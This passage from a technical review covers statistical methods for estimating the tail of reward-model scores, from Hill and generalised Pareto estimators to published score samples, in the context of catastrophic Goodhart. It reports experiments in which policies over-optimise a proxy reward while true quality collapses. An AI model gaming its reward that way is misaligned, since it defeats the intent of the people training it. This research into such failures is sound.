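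Automatic methods still require some judgement. Drees and colleagues point out that the bootstrap user must choose the resample size and the range of k to search, and that these choices affect the result in finite samples. They also tested their own rule, which picks the value with the greatest length of the logarithmic Hill plot near it. With 1,000 draws from a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, where ξ is 0.1, the rule's typical error was 0.13, which is larger than ξ itself. An established automatic rule did no better.

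### When the estimate converges

The Hill estimator doesn't need an exact power law. It is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true ξ, for independent draws from any regularly varying distribution. These are the distributions with

F̄(x) = ℓ(x)·x^(−α), where ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) → 1 as x → ∞ for every t > 0.

The factor ℓ can be a constant or a logarithm, for example, but not another power of x. David Mason proved in 1982 that the estimator is consistent if k goes to infinity while k/n goes to zero, as *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) recounts. A growing k averages out the noise, and a shrinking k/n moves the threshold further into the tail. Setting k = √n satisfies both requirements. It uses the top 100 of 10,000 scores and the top 1,000 of a million. Always using the top 5% violates the second requirement. For the Student-t distribution in the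 table, that estimate would converge to 0.41, and collecting more scores would not correct the error.

The estimate can also converge slowly. With the best k for each sample size n, the error for this distribution falls as n^(−2/7), so collecting ten times as many scores only roughly halves it. Under an exact power law, the same increase would cut the error to less than a third.

Consistency also guarantees nothing about a particular sample, because ℓ can mask the tail at any finite sample size. Voitalov and colleagues constructed a distribution that is uniform between 1 and 2 except for a fraction of 0.0002, which follows a power law with ξ = 1. A sample much smaller than 5,000 looks uniform. They also took a power law with an exponential cutoff at 500, whose true ξ is 0, and found that small samples gave estimates near ξ = 1. They conclude that no test on a finite sample can establish whether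 a distribution is regularly varying. They advise applying several consistent estimators and checking whether the estimates agree.

### Three limits for the maximum

Extreme value theory explains what ξ means when the tail is not a power law. Let M be the largest of n independent draws. If some rescaling (M − b)/a, with constants that depend on n, has a limiting distribution that is not a single point, then up to location and scale that distribution is

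exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), or exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ = 0.

The sign of ξ determines which of three types the limit is. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet limit, which arises exactly when the distribution is regularly varying. A ξ of zero gives the Gumbel limit, as with the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions. A negative ξ gives the Weibull limit, which requires an upper bound on the values, as with the uniform distribution.

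The types of tail differ in how the maximum grows with the number of draws, n. Under a power law with α = 3, the typical maximum grows as n^(1/3), so it doubles when n increases eightfold. Under an exponential distribution with rate 1, the same increase raises it by log 8, about 2.1, regardless of n. Under a uniform distribution, the gap between the maximum and the upper bound shrinks to about an eighth of its size.

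The same ξ governs the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. For distributions with one of the three limits, the excess approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale that depends on u. At ξ = 0 this becomes the exponential tail e^(−y/σ), and for negative ξ the distribution ends at y = −σ/ξ. An exact power law is the special case σ = ξu. The Hill estimator takes this relation for granted, but adding a constant to every score breaks it, which is one way in which the estimator can mislead on reward scores.

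### Estimators that can return zero

If the top scores are positive and not all equal, every log ratio average is positive, so the Hill estimator reports a positive ξ for any distribution at all. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), in *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution*, proved that it converges to the larger of ξ and 0. It therefore approaches zero for a normal distribution but can never reach it in a sample, and it cannot detect a negative ξ. They proposed adding a correction based on the average squared log ratio M:

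ξ̂ + 1 − ½·(1 − ξ̂²/M)^(−1).

When ξ is positive, M approaches 2ξ², so the correction goes to zero and leaves the Hill estimate. When ξ is negative, the Hill part goes to zero and the correction converges to ξ. On the ten scores above with k = 5, this moment estimator gives 0.40, while the Hill estimator gives 0.51.

Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, worked under a condition that all common continuous distributions satisfy. The estimator named after him compares two gaps:

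(1/log 2) · log[(X₍ₖ₎ − X₍₂ₖ₎)/(X₍₂ₖ₎ − X₍₄ₖ₎)].

For an exponential tail, halving the rank adds about the same amount to the score each time, so the gaps are about equal and the estimate is close to 0. For a power law, the upper gap is 2^ξ times the lower one. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the estimate. The estimate is also very unstable, falling from 2.58 at k = 1 to 0.28 at k = 2 in the worked example.

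A third option is to fit ξ and σ of the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses by maximum likelihood. To choose the threshold u, lecture slides from TU Graz (2018) recommend plotting the average excess over u against u and setting the threshold where the plot becomes straight. The line's slope is ξ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, so a level line indicates ξ = 0.

This flexibility costs precision. The table gives approximate standard errors, ignoring bias, when each estimator uses about 100 top scores.

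| Estimator | Standard error at ξ = 1/3 | Standard error at ξ = 0 | Same result if all scores shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.03 | not applicable | no |
| Moment | 0.11 | 0.10 | no |
| Generalised Pareto | 0.13 | 0.10 | yes |
| Pickands | 0.38 | 0.36 | yes |

At ξ = 1/3, the generalised Pareto fit has four times the standard error of the Hill estimator, so it needs sixteen times as many excesses for the same precision. The Hill estimate is valid only if the tail is close to a power law. If that is in doubt, the moment and generalised Pareto estimates are more informative, although neither can distinguish a ξ of 0.1 from zero with 100 top scores.

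When the scores are normal, more data helps less than one might expect. Dekkers and colleagues found that their usual error formula requires k to grow more slowly than (log n)² in this case. Since (log n)² is 85 for 10,000 scores and 191 for a million, a hundredfold larger sample little more than doubles it. *Estimating Power-Law Tails*, a chapter in Nair, Wierman and Zwart's (2022) textbook on heavy tails, presents all four estimators, along with PLFIT and the double bootstrap.

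### Quantile plots

Quantile plots show the shape of the tail without reducing it to one number. A researcher sorts the scores and plots each against the value at the same rank in a reference distribution. If the scores follow the reference distribution, apart from location and scale, the points lie close to a straight line.

With a normal reference, points that curve upward at the right indicate a tail heavier than normal. Even the exponential, which is light-tailed, curves upward on this plot, so an exponential reference is more useful for deciding whether a tail is heavy. A third version, the Pareto quantile plot, uses the exponential reference but plots the logs of the scores, so that a power law gives a straight line with slope ξ. Reynkens notes in the documentation of a statistics package that the Hill estimate is an estimate of the slope of the last k points, with the line forced through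 the threshold point.

The table compares four distributions in their standard forms, with α = 3 for the power law. An exponential reference rises by equal steps from one column to the next, so a distribution's plot is straight if its values also rise by equal steps.

| Distribution | Exceeded by 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Exponential plot | Pareto plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | bends down | bends down |
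| Exponential | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 | straight | bends down |
| Lognormal | 3.60 | 10.2 | 22.0 | bends up | bends down |
| Power law | 2.15 | 4.64 | 10.0 | bends up | straight |

It helps to draw exponential and Pareto plots beside a Hill plot because Hill estimates can be positive even when ξ is 0, as they are at every k for the lognormal. An upward bend on the exponential plot together with a downward bend on the Pareto plot suggests a tail that is heavy but lighter than any power law.

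The last few points on a quantile plot deserve little weight. The plot positions the largest of 1,000 scores as if the chance of exceeding it were about one in 1,000, but the true chance can easily be anywhere from one in 270 to one in 40,000. A single point far above the line may therefore be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for a steady bend through the top hundred points.

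## Why can the Hill estimator mislead on reward scores?

The Hill estimator assumes that the scores above the threshold follow a power law measured from zero. Reward scores may have a tail of some other shape, and their zero point is arbitrary. The resulting errors are easy to calculate, because in a large sample the estimate approaches the average log ratio of all possible scores above the threshold u:

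E[log(X/u) | X > u] = (1/F̄(u)) · ∫ F̄(x)/x dx, with the integral running from u to infinity.

For a power law, this average equals ξ at every threshold. For any other tail, it depends on u.

### Light tails also give positive estimates

The Hill estimate can be well above zero even when the true ξ is zero, as it is for the exponential and normal distributions. In a large sample from a unit exponential, the threshold for the top 1% is log 100, or 4.61, and the scores above it exceed it by 1 on average. The Hill estimate is the average of log(1 + excess/4.61), which is 0.18. For a standard normal, the threshold is 2.33, the average excess is 0.34 and the Hill estimate is 0.13. An analyst who took these estimates at face value would report power laws with α = 5.5 for the exponential and α = 7.7 for the normal.

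The table gives the large-sample estimate for several distributions and thresholds. The stretched exponential has F̄(x) = e^(−√x).

| Distribution | True ξ | Heavy-tailed? | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | no | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Exponential | 0 | no | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Stretched exponential | 0 | yes | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
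| Lognormal | 0 | yes | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.33 | yes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For light tails, the estimate falls toward zero as the threshold rises, but only about as fast as 1/log(1/p), where p is the fraction of scores above the threshold. For exponential scores, halving the estimate from 0.18 to 0.09 requires raising the threshold from the top 1% to the top one in 22,000. Keeping k at 100 then takes 2.2 million scores.

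The standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because it equals ξ̂/√k and so the estimate is always √k standard errors above zero. At k = 100, the estimate is ten standard errors above zero whether the scores are normal or follow a power law.

A Hill plot can mislead in the same way. With 10,000 exponential scores, the expected estimate falls from 0.21 at k = 200 to 0.16 at k = 50, where the standard error is 0.02. Random variation can easily make the plot look flat between these values of k. Exponential scores can therefore produce an estimate of 0.20, the value Kwa and colleagues read from their plot for random token sequences.

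### The estimate depends on the zero point

Adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged but changes their ratios. The next table shows the effect on the top 1% of a standard normal sample.

| Constant added to every score | Threshold | Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 12.33 | 0.03 |
| +1 | 3.33 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 0.21 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

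All five rows describe equivalent reward models, because the training loss depends only on differences between scores. Moving the threshold even closer to zero would raise the estimate without limit.

A shift can also hide a power law. For the power law with α = 3, adding 5 to every score lowers the estimate at the top 1% from 0.33 to 0.19, which is close to the estimate for an exponential. Subtracting the mean, 1.5, from the original scores instead raises the estimate to 0.44.

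In theory, the effect of a fixed shift in the scores on the Hill estimate shrinks to zero as the threshold u rises. Araújo Santos, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2006), in *Peaks Over Random Threshold Methodology for Tail Index and High Quantile Estimation*, showed that subtracting c from every score changes the estimate by about ξ/(1 + ξ) · c/u, where ξ is the tail index. With ξ = 1/3 and c = 1, the change is 0.25/u. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a threshold of 25, which only about one score in 15,600 exceeds.

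They also illustrated the danger with samples of 500 observations from a power law with ξ = 1. After they added 100 to every observation, extrapolations based on the Hill estimator were badly wrong. The plots had stable stretches far from the correct value, so a level stretch does not rule out a bad zero point.

PORT-Hill (for "peaks over random threshold") subtracts a chosen quantile of the sample, such as the median, before applying the Hill estimator, so any constant added to all scores cancels. The estimate still depends on which quantile the analyst chooses. On normal scores, subtracting the median gives an estimate of 0.13, while subtracting the 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above the mean, gives 0.21. PORT-Hill makes estimates from different reward models comparable, but it doesn't find the zero point from which the tail looks most like a power law.

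Aban and Meerschaert (2001), in *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, estimated that zero point from the data. They fitted the tail C(x − s)^(−α) by maximum likelihood, with the shift s as an extra unknown. The estimate of ξ is the usual Hill formula applied to the scores minus s, and s solves

α/(X₍ₖ₊₁₎ − s) = (α + 1) · (average of 1/(X₍ᵢ₎ − s) over the top k).

For top scores of 40, 16, 15, 12 and 11 above a threshold of 10, the solution is s ≈ −4.8, which lowers the estimate of ξ from 0.51 to 0.39.

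Aban and Meerschaert tested the shifted Hill estimator on 1,000 samples of 20,000 draws each from a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution with ξ = 0.556. Using the top 500 draws, the ordinary Hill estimator averaged 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.019. The shifted version averaged 0.592 with a standard deviation of 0.068, so it was much closer to the true value but less precise. The best shift was about 1.5, although the distribution's mean, median and mode were all zero, so centring the scores is not enough to remove the error. For distributions with much heavier tails, however, the ordinary estimator did better.

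Their equation always has a solution if the standard deviation of the excesses over the threshold is larger than the mean. That comparison is also a useful check because shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. At the top 1%, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.92 for a normal, 1 for an exponential, 1.3 for a lognormal and 1.7 for the power law with α = 3. With 100 excesses from an exponential, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.1, so it can't distinguish a normal from an exponential but can often detect a heavier tail.

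Other estimators remove the dependence on the zero point. *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (2008) builds on a 2001 estimator by Fraga Alves, which measures the highest scores from a lower-ranked score instead of from zero. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (2009) searches for a good shift and threshold together. According to the paper, a bad shift also shortens the usable part of the tail, which makes the estimate noisier.

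All these methods still assume a power law. When the scores may well have a light tail, a generalised Pareto fit to the excesses is the better choice, despite its larger standard error.

### Some heavy tails have ξ = 0

Even with a perfect estimate of ξ, we could not always tell whether catastrophic Goodhart is possible, because Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues also covers heavy-tailed distributions with ξ = 0, such as the stretched exponential. For stretched exponential scores, the construction in their proof raises the mean score by 10.6 with a KL divergence of 0.26 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and by 10.1 with 0.031 nats at a threshold of 100,000.

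Kwa and colleagues assume that the line in a Hill plot should stabilise if the distribution is heavy-tailed. This is true of power laws. A lognormal is also heavy-tailed, but its line keeps falling, from 0.34 at the top 1% to 0.24 at the top 0.01%. A line that fails to stabilise is therefore evidence against a power law but not against a heavy tail.

At the top 1% of scores, the Hill estimate for the lognormal is 0.34, practically the same as the power law's 0.33. Telling them apart with k = 100 takes about a million scores. With that many, the lognormal's estimate falls to 0.24, about three standard errors below the power law's.

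The sub-Weibull parameter θ gives a finer scale for tails with ξ = 0. It is 2 for a normal tail and 1 for an exponential one. Zhang and colleagues' condition is an upper bound, so a normal variable also satisfies it with θ = ½. The informative value is the largest θ for which the bound holds. Lognormals and power laws don't satisfy the bound for any θ > 0, so θ can't distinguish between them.

The parameter θ also determines how fast the best of N scores grows with N. Zhang and colleagues proved that for θ below 1 the expected maximum grows at most as fast as (log N)^(1/θ), and that some distributions reach this rate. Between N = 100 and N = 10,000, the typical maximum doubles for an exponential distribution, quadruples for θ = ½, and grows 4.6-fold for a power law with α = 3. The last two are close, so the practical difference between ξ = 0 and ξ = 1/3 can be small over this range.

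A Hill estimate can be converted into a rough estimate of θ. If X has the tail function e^(−x^θ), then X^θ is a unit exponential, so every log ratio of X is 1/θ times the corresponding log ratio of an exponential. Dividing the exponential's value in the first table by the observed Hill estimate therefore gives θ. The results for the five distributions are:

| Distribution | True θ | Apparent θ at the top 1% | Apparent θ at the top 0.01% |
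|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched exponential | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lognormal | none | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Power law, α = 3 | none | 0.55 | 0.30 |

At the top 1%, the apparent θ is almost the same for the three heavy tails and well below 1 for all of them, so it separates heavy from light tails better than it identifies the kind of heavy tail. Like the Hill estimate, it depends on the zero point. Subtracting the mean from exponential scores lowers it from 1 to 0.81, which would wrongly suggest a slightly heavy tail.

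*The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (Gomes, 2024) describes the same family of tails by the Weibull tail coefficient ω, which corresponds to 1/θ. Their maxima approach the ξ = 0 limit very slowly. Before they reach it, tails with ω above 1 look more like power laws, and tails with ω below 1 look bounded above. This also affects the generalised Pareto fit, where matching the ratio of standard deviation to mean at the top 1% gives ξ = 0.21 for a lognormal and −0.09 for a normal. A moderately positive ξ is therefore a warning of a heavy tail, though not necessarily a power law, and a slightly negative ξ doesn't prove that the scores have an upper bound.

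### Changing the scale without changing the ranking

Applying an increasing function to the scores keeps the ranking of responses but can turn a light tail into a heavy one. If a score U is exponential with rate 3, then e^U follows a power law with α = 3, and if U is normal, then e^U is lognormal. Taking logs reverses both changes.

Raising positive scores to the power κ multiplies every log ratio, and therefore the Hill estimate, by κ. For example, normal scores that give an estimate of 0.13 at the top 1% give 1.04 after being raised to the eighth power. Taken at face value, 1.04 implies a power law with an infinite mean, but the true ξ is still zero and all moments are finite.

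Replacing a reward U with e^U greatly changes the result of training with a KL penalty of weight β. If U is standard normal and β is 1, the optimal policy raises the mean score by 1, but with e^U as the reward, no optimal policy exists for any β.

Zhang and colleagues showed the practical effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores raised to powers of 1, 6, 8 and 10. Under a KL penalty, the powers above 1 produced clear over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Adding random noise to make the tail heavier produced the same pattern. The power transform may not fully isolate the effect of the tail's shape, since it also changes the size of the rewards. For example, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 when raised to the power of 8, while the weight of the KL penalty, β, stays at 1.

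Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so none of these transforms affects it. Gui and colleagues express its expected utility as

V(N) = ∫ Q(r) · N · r^(N−1) dr, with r running from 0 to 1,

where r is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower and Q(r) is the average true utility of responses at that rank. The numerical scores don't appear in the formula. The weight N · r^(N−1) concentrates near r = 1: at N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of responses 47% of the time.

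This result is consistent with the finding that heavy-tailed errors eventually make best-of-N useless, because that finding concerns the tail of an error that is independent of utility, not the tail of the score. In the earlier example with half of the responses correct and Student-t errors, the winner's chance of being correct returns to 50% as N grows. Taking the signed cube root of every score makes the tail lighter but leaves the winners and the 50% limit unchanged. If the errors are normal instead, the chance goes to 100%, even if the scores are exponentiated and become lognormal.

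You can't predict how best-of-N will perform from the tail of the scores alone. The tails of utility and error need to be measured on the scale where the two add together, and nobody knows in advance whether a reward model's scores are on that scale. For training with a KL penalty, the relevant scale is that of the reward the training algorithm uses, after any clipping or normalisation.

### Pooling prompts with different spreads

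Suppose the scores for every prompt are normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for 90% of prompts and 3 for the other 10%. If an analyst pools equal numbers of responses from all prompts, the threshold for the top 1% is 3.85, and 99.5% of the scores above it come from the prompts with standard deviation 3. Those scores are roughly the top 10% for their own prompts, so the Hill estimate is 0.29, the value for the top 10% of a normal distribution. The estimate from the top 1% of any single prompt's scores would be 0.13.

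When the spread of scores varies more across prompts, pooling can even create a true power law. Suppose each prompt's scores are normal with standard deviation s, and 3/s² varies across prompts as a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The pooled scores then follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has ξ = 1/3.

Using that pooled tail to assess catastrophic Goodhart would lead to the wrong conclusion, because a policy chooses responses and not prompts. For a prompt whose scores have standard deviation s, a divergence of d nats can raise the mean score by at most s√(2d). If the policy distributes its divergence across prompts as efficiently as possible, the average gain is √(2d · E[s²]), where d is now the average divergence. In this example E[s²] is 3, so an average divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the mean score by at most 0.95. Applying Theorem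 1 to the pooled scores would suggest that the gain has no limit.

Differences in average score between prompts can instead lower the pooled estimate. If all prompts have a standard deviation of 1 but 10% of them average 3 points higher, the pooled estimate at the top 1% is 0.10, lower than for a single prompt, because the higher average acts like a constant added to the scores that reach the top.

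*Time-Varying Tails* (2026) addresses a similar problem in data whose distribution changes over time. It warns that changes in scale can affect the estimated shape of the tail. To prevent this, it compares all observations in a local window with one common threshold. The equivalent for reward scores is a separate threshold for each prompt. An analyst can subtract each prompt's median, compute log ratios from that prompt's top scores, and average the ratios across prompts. Multiplying a prompt's scores by a constant then does not change the estimate. With 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts, the top ten for each prompt supply 1,000 log ratios.

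Averaging the Hill estimates across prompts can hide a few heavy-tailed ones. If one prompt in 100 had a power-law tail with ξ = 1/3 and the rest were normal, the average would rise only from 0.130 to 0.132. The individual estimates are therefore worth examining too, but they are noisy because each uses only ten top scores, so the prompts with the highest estimates need to be tested again with new, larger samples.

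### A protocol for estimating the tail

1. Sample from the base policy on the prompts and at the settings that optimisation will use. Record the scores after any clipping, normalisation or other transform that training applies.

2. Draw at least 1,000 responses per prompt and subtract each prompt's median score. Compute estimates prompt by prompt, and divide by each prompt's interquartile range before making any pooled plot.

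3. Draw exponential and Pareto quantile plots. An upward bend on the exponential plot is the main warning sign, whether or not the Pareto plot is straight.

4. Compute the Hill estimate over a range of k, and repeat it after subtracting a different quantile. Manjunath and Caeiro, in *PORT.Hill*, document an R function for this. If the choice of quantile changes the answer much, don't interpret the estimate as a tail index.

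5. Run the same code on simulated normal, exponential and lognormal scores with the same number of prompts and responses. Compare the observed estimate with these results and not with zero.

6. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses and report the interval for ξ, including any negative part. Report the apparent θ at several thresholds as well, since an interval for ξ that contains zero doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

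7. If the task has checkable answers, plot the log of the tail function for incorrect responses alone, as Gui and colleagues recommend. Among responses with the same true utility, differences in score are differences in error.

8. State how far into the tail the sample reaches. If none of 10,000 independent responses shows a certain kind of failure, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. An optimiser may find such responses even though the sample contains none.

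## What do sampled scores from open reward models look like?

Most published samples of scores from open reward models look light-tailed, but few studies have examined the upper tail closely. Kwa and colleagues examined it for two reward models. Later work covers newer reward models and far more responses, but it mostly describes whole distributions rather than their tails.

### Two reward models and three sets of texts

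Kwa and colleagues chose a small and a medium-sized reward model that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The small one came from the OpenAssistant project and builds on the language model Pythia 1.4B, and the medium one was Starling 7B-alpha, which has seven billion parameters.

Each reward model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly at random. (The paper's text lists Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but that is a chat model, and the plots show scores from Starling.) Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated at temperature 1, that is, by sampling from its unmodified probabilities.

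| | Pythia, random tokens | Starling, random tokens | Starling, Llama's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | roughly normal | one peak, slight right skew | left skew |
| Normal plot | roughly straight | heavier than normal | roughly straight |
| Hill plot | none | about 0.20 at larger k, unstable at smaller k | does not settle |
| Exponential plot | none | fits a light or a heavy tail, with one outlier | bends down |
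| Reading by Kwa and colleagues | light | ambiguous | light |

The exponential plot is the best evidence that Starling's scores for Llama's texts have a light tail. On this plot the scores bend down, as normally distributed scores would, whereas lognormals and power laws bend up. Kwa and colleagues also cite the fact that the Hill plot doesn't settle, but this is evidence only against a power law.

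Pythia's normal plot is nearly straight, which is enough to rule out most heavy tails over the range of the sample, but Pythia scored only random tokens.

So only one of the three sets, Llama's texts, resembles the output of a base policy, and only loosely, because each text began with five random tokens instead of a user's question. The scores could be distributed differently for answers to real questions, or for answers much longer than 133 tokens.

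*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), a paper about false positives in this kind of analysis, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a generalised Pareto distribution nor ran a parameter-stability analysis, which repeats the fit at several thresholds to see whether the estimate of ξ changes. The paper gives the standard error of the ξ estimate as (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. The top 1% of 30,000 scores supplies 300 excesses, so the standard error would be 0.06 if ξ is 0 and 0.07 if ξ is 0.2. The existing sample was therefore large enough to distinguish these two values in most cases, and the result would not have depended on Starling's arbitrary zero point.

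### The estimate of 0.20 for random tokens

Exponential scores can give a Hill estimate of 0.20, which would mean α = 5 if the scores followed a power law. The table shows the expected Hill estimate for 30,000 scores from three distributions in their standard forms.

| k | Normal | Exponential | Power law, α = 5 | Standard error at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
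| 300 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

At k = 500, the exponential and the power law give the same estimate. As k decreases from 1,000 to 100, the exponential's estimate falls by more than a third, while the power law's stays level. The difference should be visible at k = 100, where the two expected values are 0.05 apart, or two and a half standard errors. However, Kwa and colleagues saw the line fluctuate in this part of the plot.

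The Hill estimate also depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which adds uncertainty, and the paper mentions no correction for this. If Starling's average score for random tokens were one standard deviation below zero, normally distributed scores would give an estimate of 0.21 at k = 300. If the average were above zero, scores with a real power-law tail could give an estimate well below their true ξ.

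Kwa and colleagues concluded that the Hill estimate was consistent with a light tail. The table supports that conclusion, but their own rule contradicts it. When the line for Llama's texts did not settle, they took this as a sign that the texts gave no evidence of a heavy tail. By that rule, a line that settles near 0.20 should have counted as evidence for one. The rule is unreliable in both directions, because an exponential sample can look level over a limited range of k.

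The other sign of a heavy tail was a single outlier on the exponential plot, which is weak evidence. In a sample from an exponential distribution, the gap between the two highest scores is itself exponentially distributed, with a mean equal to the distribution's scale, so it is more than three times that scale in 5% of samples. The normal plot isn't conclusive either, since an exponential tail would also look heavier than normal.

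The random-token scores are therefore compatible with an exponential tail, a power law with α near 5, or something in between. Kwa and colleagues needed only about five hours on one H100 graphics processor to produce all their plots, so sampling ten times as many random sequences would be practical. With 300,000 scores, the Hill estimate at k = 500 would fall from 0.20 to about 0.14 for the exponential tail but stay at 0.20 for the power law.

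### Six newer reward models

A much larger set of scores comes from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026). The paper uses a public data set of about 29 million responses, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model that tried to solve it. The problems come from two mathematics benchmarks (MATH and GSM8K), a collection of formal proofs (MiniF2F) and a set of programming contests (CodeContests).

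Six reward models from near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking scored them. Four belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One of these builds on Llama 3.1 8B, and the other three build on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The remaining two models, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one called RAMO, also build on Llama 3.1 8B.

Yano and colleagues report summary statistics for 36 sets of scores, which cover three combinations of benchmark and language model and separate correct from incorrect responses. Skewness ranges from −1.6 to 0.41, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential. In 26 of the 36 sets, the right tail is shorter than the left.

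Low skewness makes it unlikely that any of the sampled responses scored extremely high. Replacing one of 10,000 normally distributed scores with a score 50 standard deviations above the mean would raise the skewness from 0 to about 9. Skewness is much less sensitive to moderately high scores, and a long left tail can hide a slightly heavy right tail.

For one combination, MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, Yano and colleagues also fitted nine families of distributions by maximum likelihood. They checked each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which takes a weighted average of the squared gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The weight is 1/(F(1 − F)), where F is the fitted cumulative probability, so a gap at the 99th percentile counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median.

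The next table gives the percentage of problems that each family described well enough to pass, for five sets of Skywork scores.

| Family | Upper tail | Llama 8B, incorrect | Qwen 1.7B, incorrect | Qwen 4B, incorrect | Qwen 8B, incorrect | Qwen 8B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 45 | 23 | 20 | 9 | 41 |
| Student-t | power law | 48 | 27 | 21 | 9 | 42 |
| Skew-normal | light | 67 | 43 | 55 | 41 | 56 |
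| Skew-t | power law | 63 | 35 | 52 | 34 | 50 |
| Generalised normal | light or heavy | 52 | 45 | 31 | 28 | 62 |
| Logistic | exponential | 34 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 31 |
| Laplace | exponential | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Johnson S_U | heavy, ξ = 0 | 62 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 54 |
| Gumbel | exponential | 1 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 14 |

The skew-normal, a normal distribution stretched to one side, has the highest pass rate in two of the five sets and ties for first with the Johnson S_U in a third. The generalised normal, whose density falls as e^(−|x|^b) with an adjustable b, has the highest pass rate in the other two.

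The Student-t, which adds a parameter to the normal distribution that can make the tails heavier, raises the pass rate by at most 4 percentage points. Allowing the normal to be skewed raises it by 15 to 35 points, so the scores depart from a normal distribution mainly because they are lopsided. The generalised normal is symmetric like the Student-t, but its tails can also be lighter than normal, and it raises the pass rate by 7 to 22 points. This suggests that many of the score distributions are flatter than a normal, with shorter tails.

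These fits still cannot rule out a heavy upper tail. The Johnson S_U, which passes almost as often as the skew-normal, has a tail like a lognormal's, so Theorem 1 applies to it. It can pass because some parameter values make it very close to a normal distribution over the range that contains nearly all the scores.

The samples behind the fits also seem to have been small. For incorrect responses scored by the 8B Qwen version, the average AIC (a measure of fit equal to twice the number of parameters minus twice the total log-likelihood) is about 1,700, and the average log-likelihood per score is −2.9. Dividing 1,700 by 2 × 2.9 gives about 290 scores per problem rather than 10,000, so the top 1% is about three scores.

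Yano and colleagues conclude that real rewards are described reasonably well by "distributions with max-stability", meaning those whose maxima approach one of the three extreme value limits. The Gumbel itself fits poorly, but this doesn't contradict their conclusion, since only the maxima need to approach it. The conclusion doesn't establish whether the tails are light or heavy, because the nine families include both. The full data set could be used to distinguish them. With 10,000 scores for each problem, a generalised Pareto fit to the top 1% would have a standard error of about 0.1 per problem, and averaging over a hundred problems would reduce it to about 0.01.

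### Evidence from other studies

One paper, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), examines the upper tail separately because it tries to predict the best score among N responses from a smaller sample, which requires extrapolating the tail. In its plots for various prompts and language models, the body of the distribution is often skewed, but the part above a high quantile closely matches the upper end of a normal distribution. The paper then assumes this shape. The plots agree with the skewed but otherwise unremarkable distributions in the larger data set, and they are more relevant to the tail because a poor fit in the body cannot affect the comparison.

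*Sample, Don't Search* (2025), which proposes a way to align language models at inference time, assumes that rewards follow a mixture of normal distributions and offers empirical support in an appendix. It also shows, using simulated normal draws, that the distribution of the maximum is close to the Gumbel limit for 32 or more draws. Because the draws were simulated, this result provides no evidence about reward models. *Best-of-Tails* computes Hill estimates from the reward scores for each prompt, but they measure how scores cluster below a fixed ceiling of 1.

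Zhang and colleagues state that common open reward models are roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they present no survey of those models. They cite earlier analyses that assume rather than measure that scores are roughly normal. Their own evidence is histograms and normal probability plots for one reward model with half a billion parameters, which they trained. Their introduction also cites Kwa and colleagues for the claim that reward-model scores are heavy-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues found the opposite.

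The statement may well be true, since the independent measurements agree with it. But it should not count as an additional measurement beyond that single small model.

### What a sample cannot exclude

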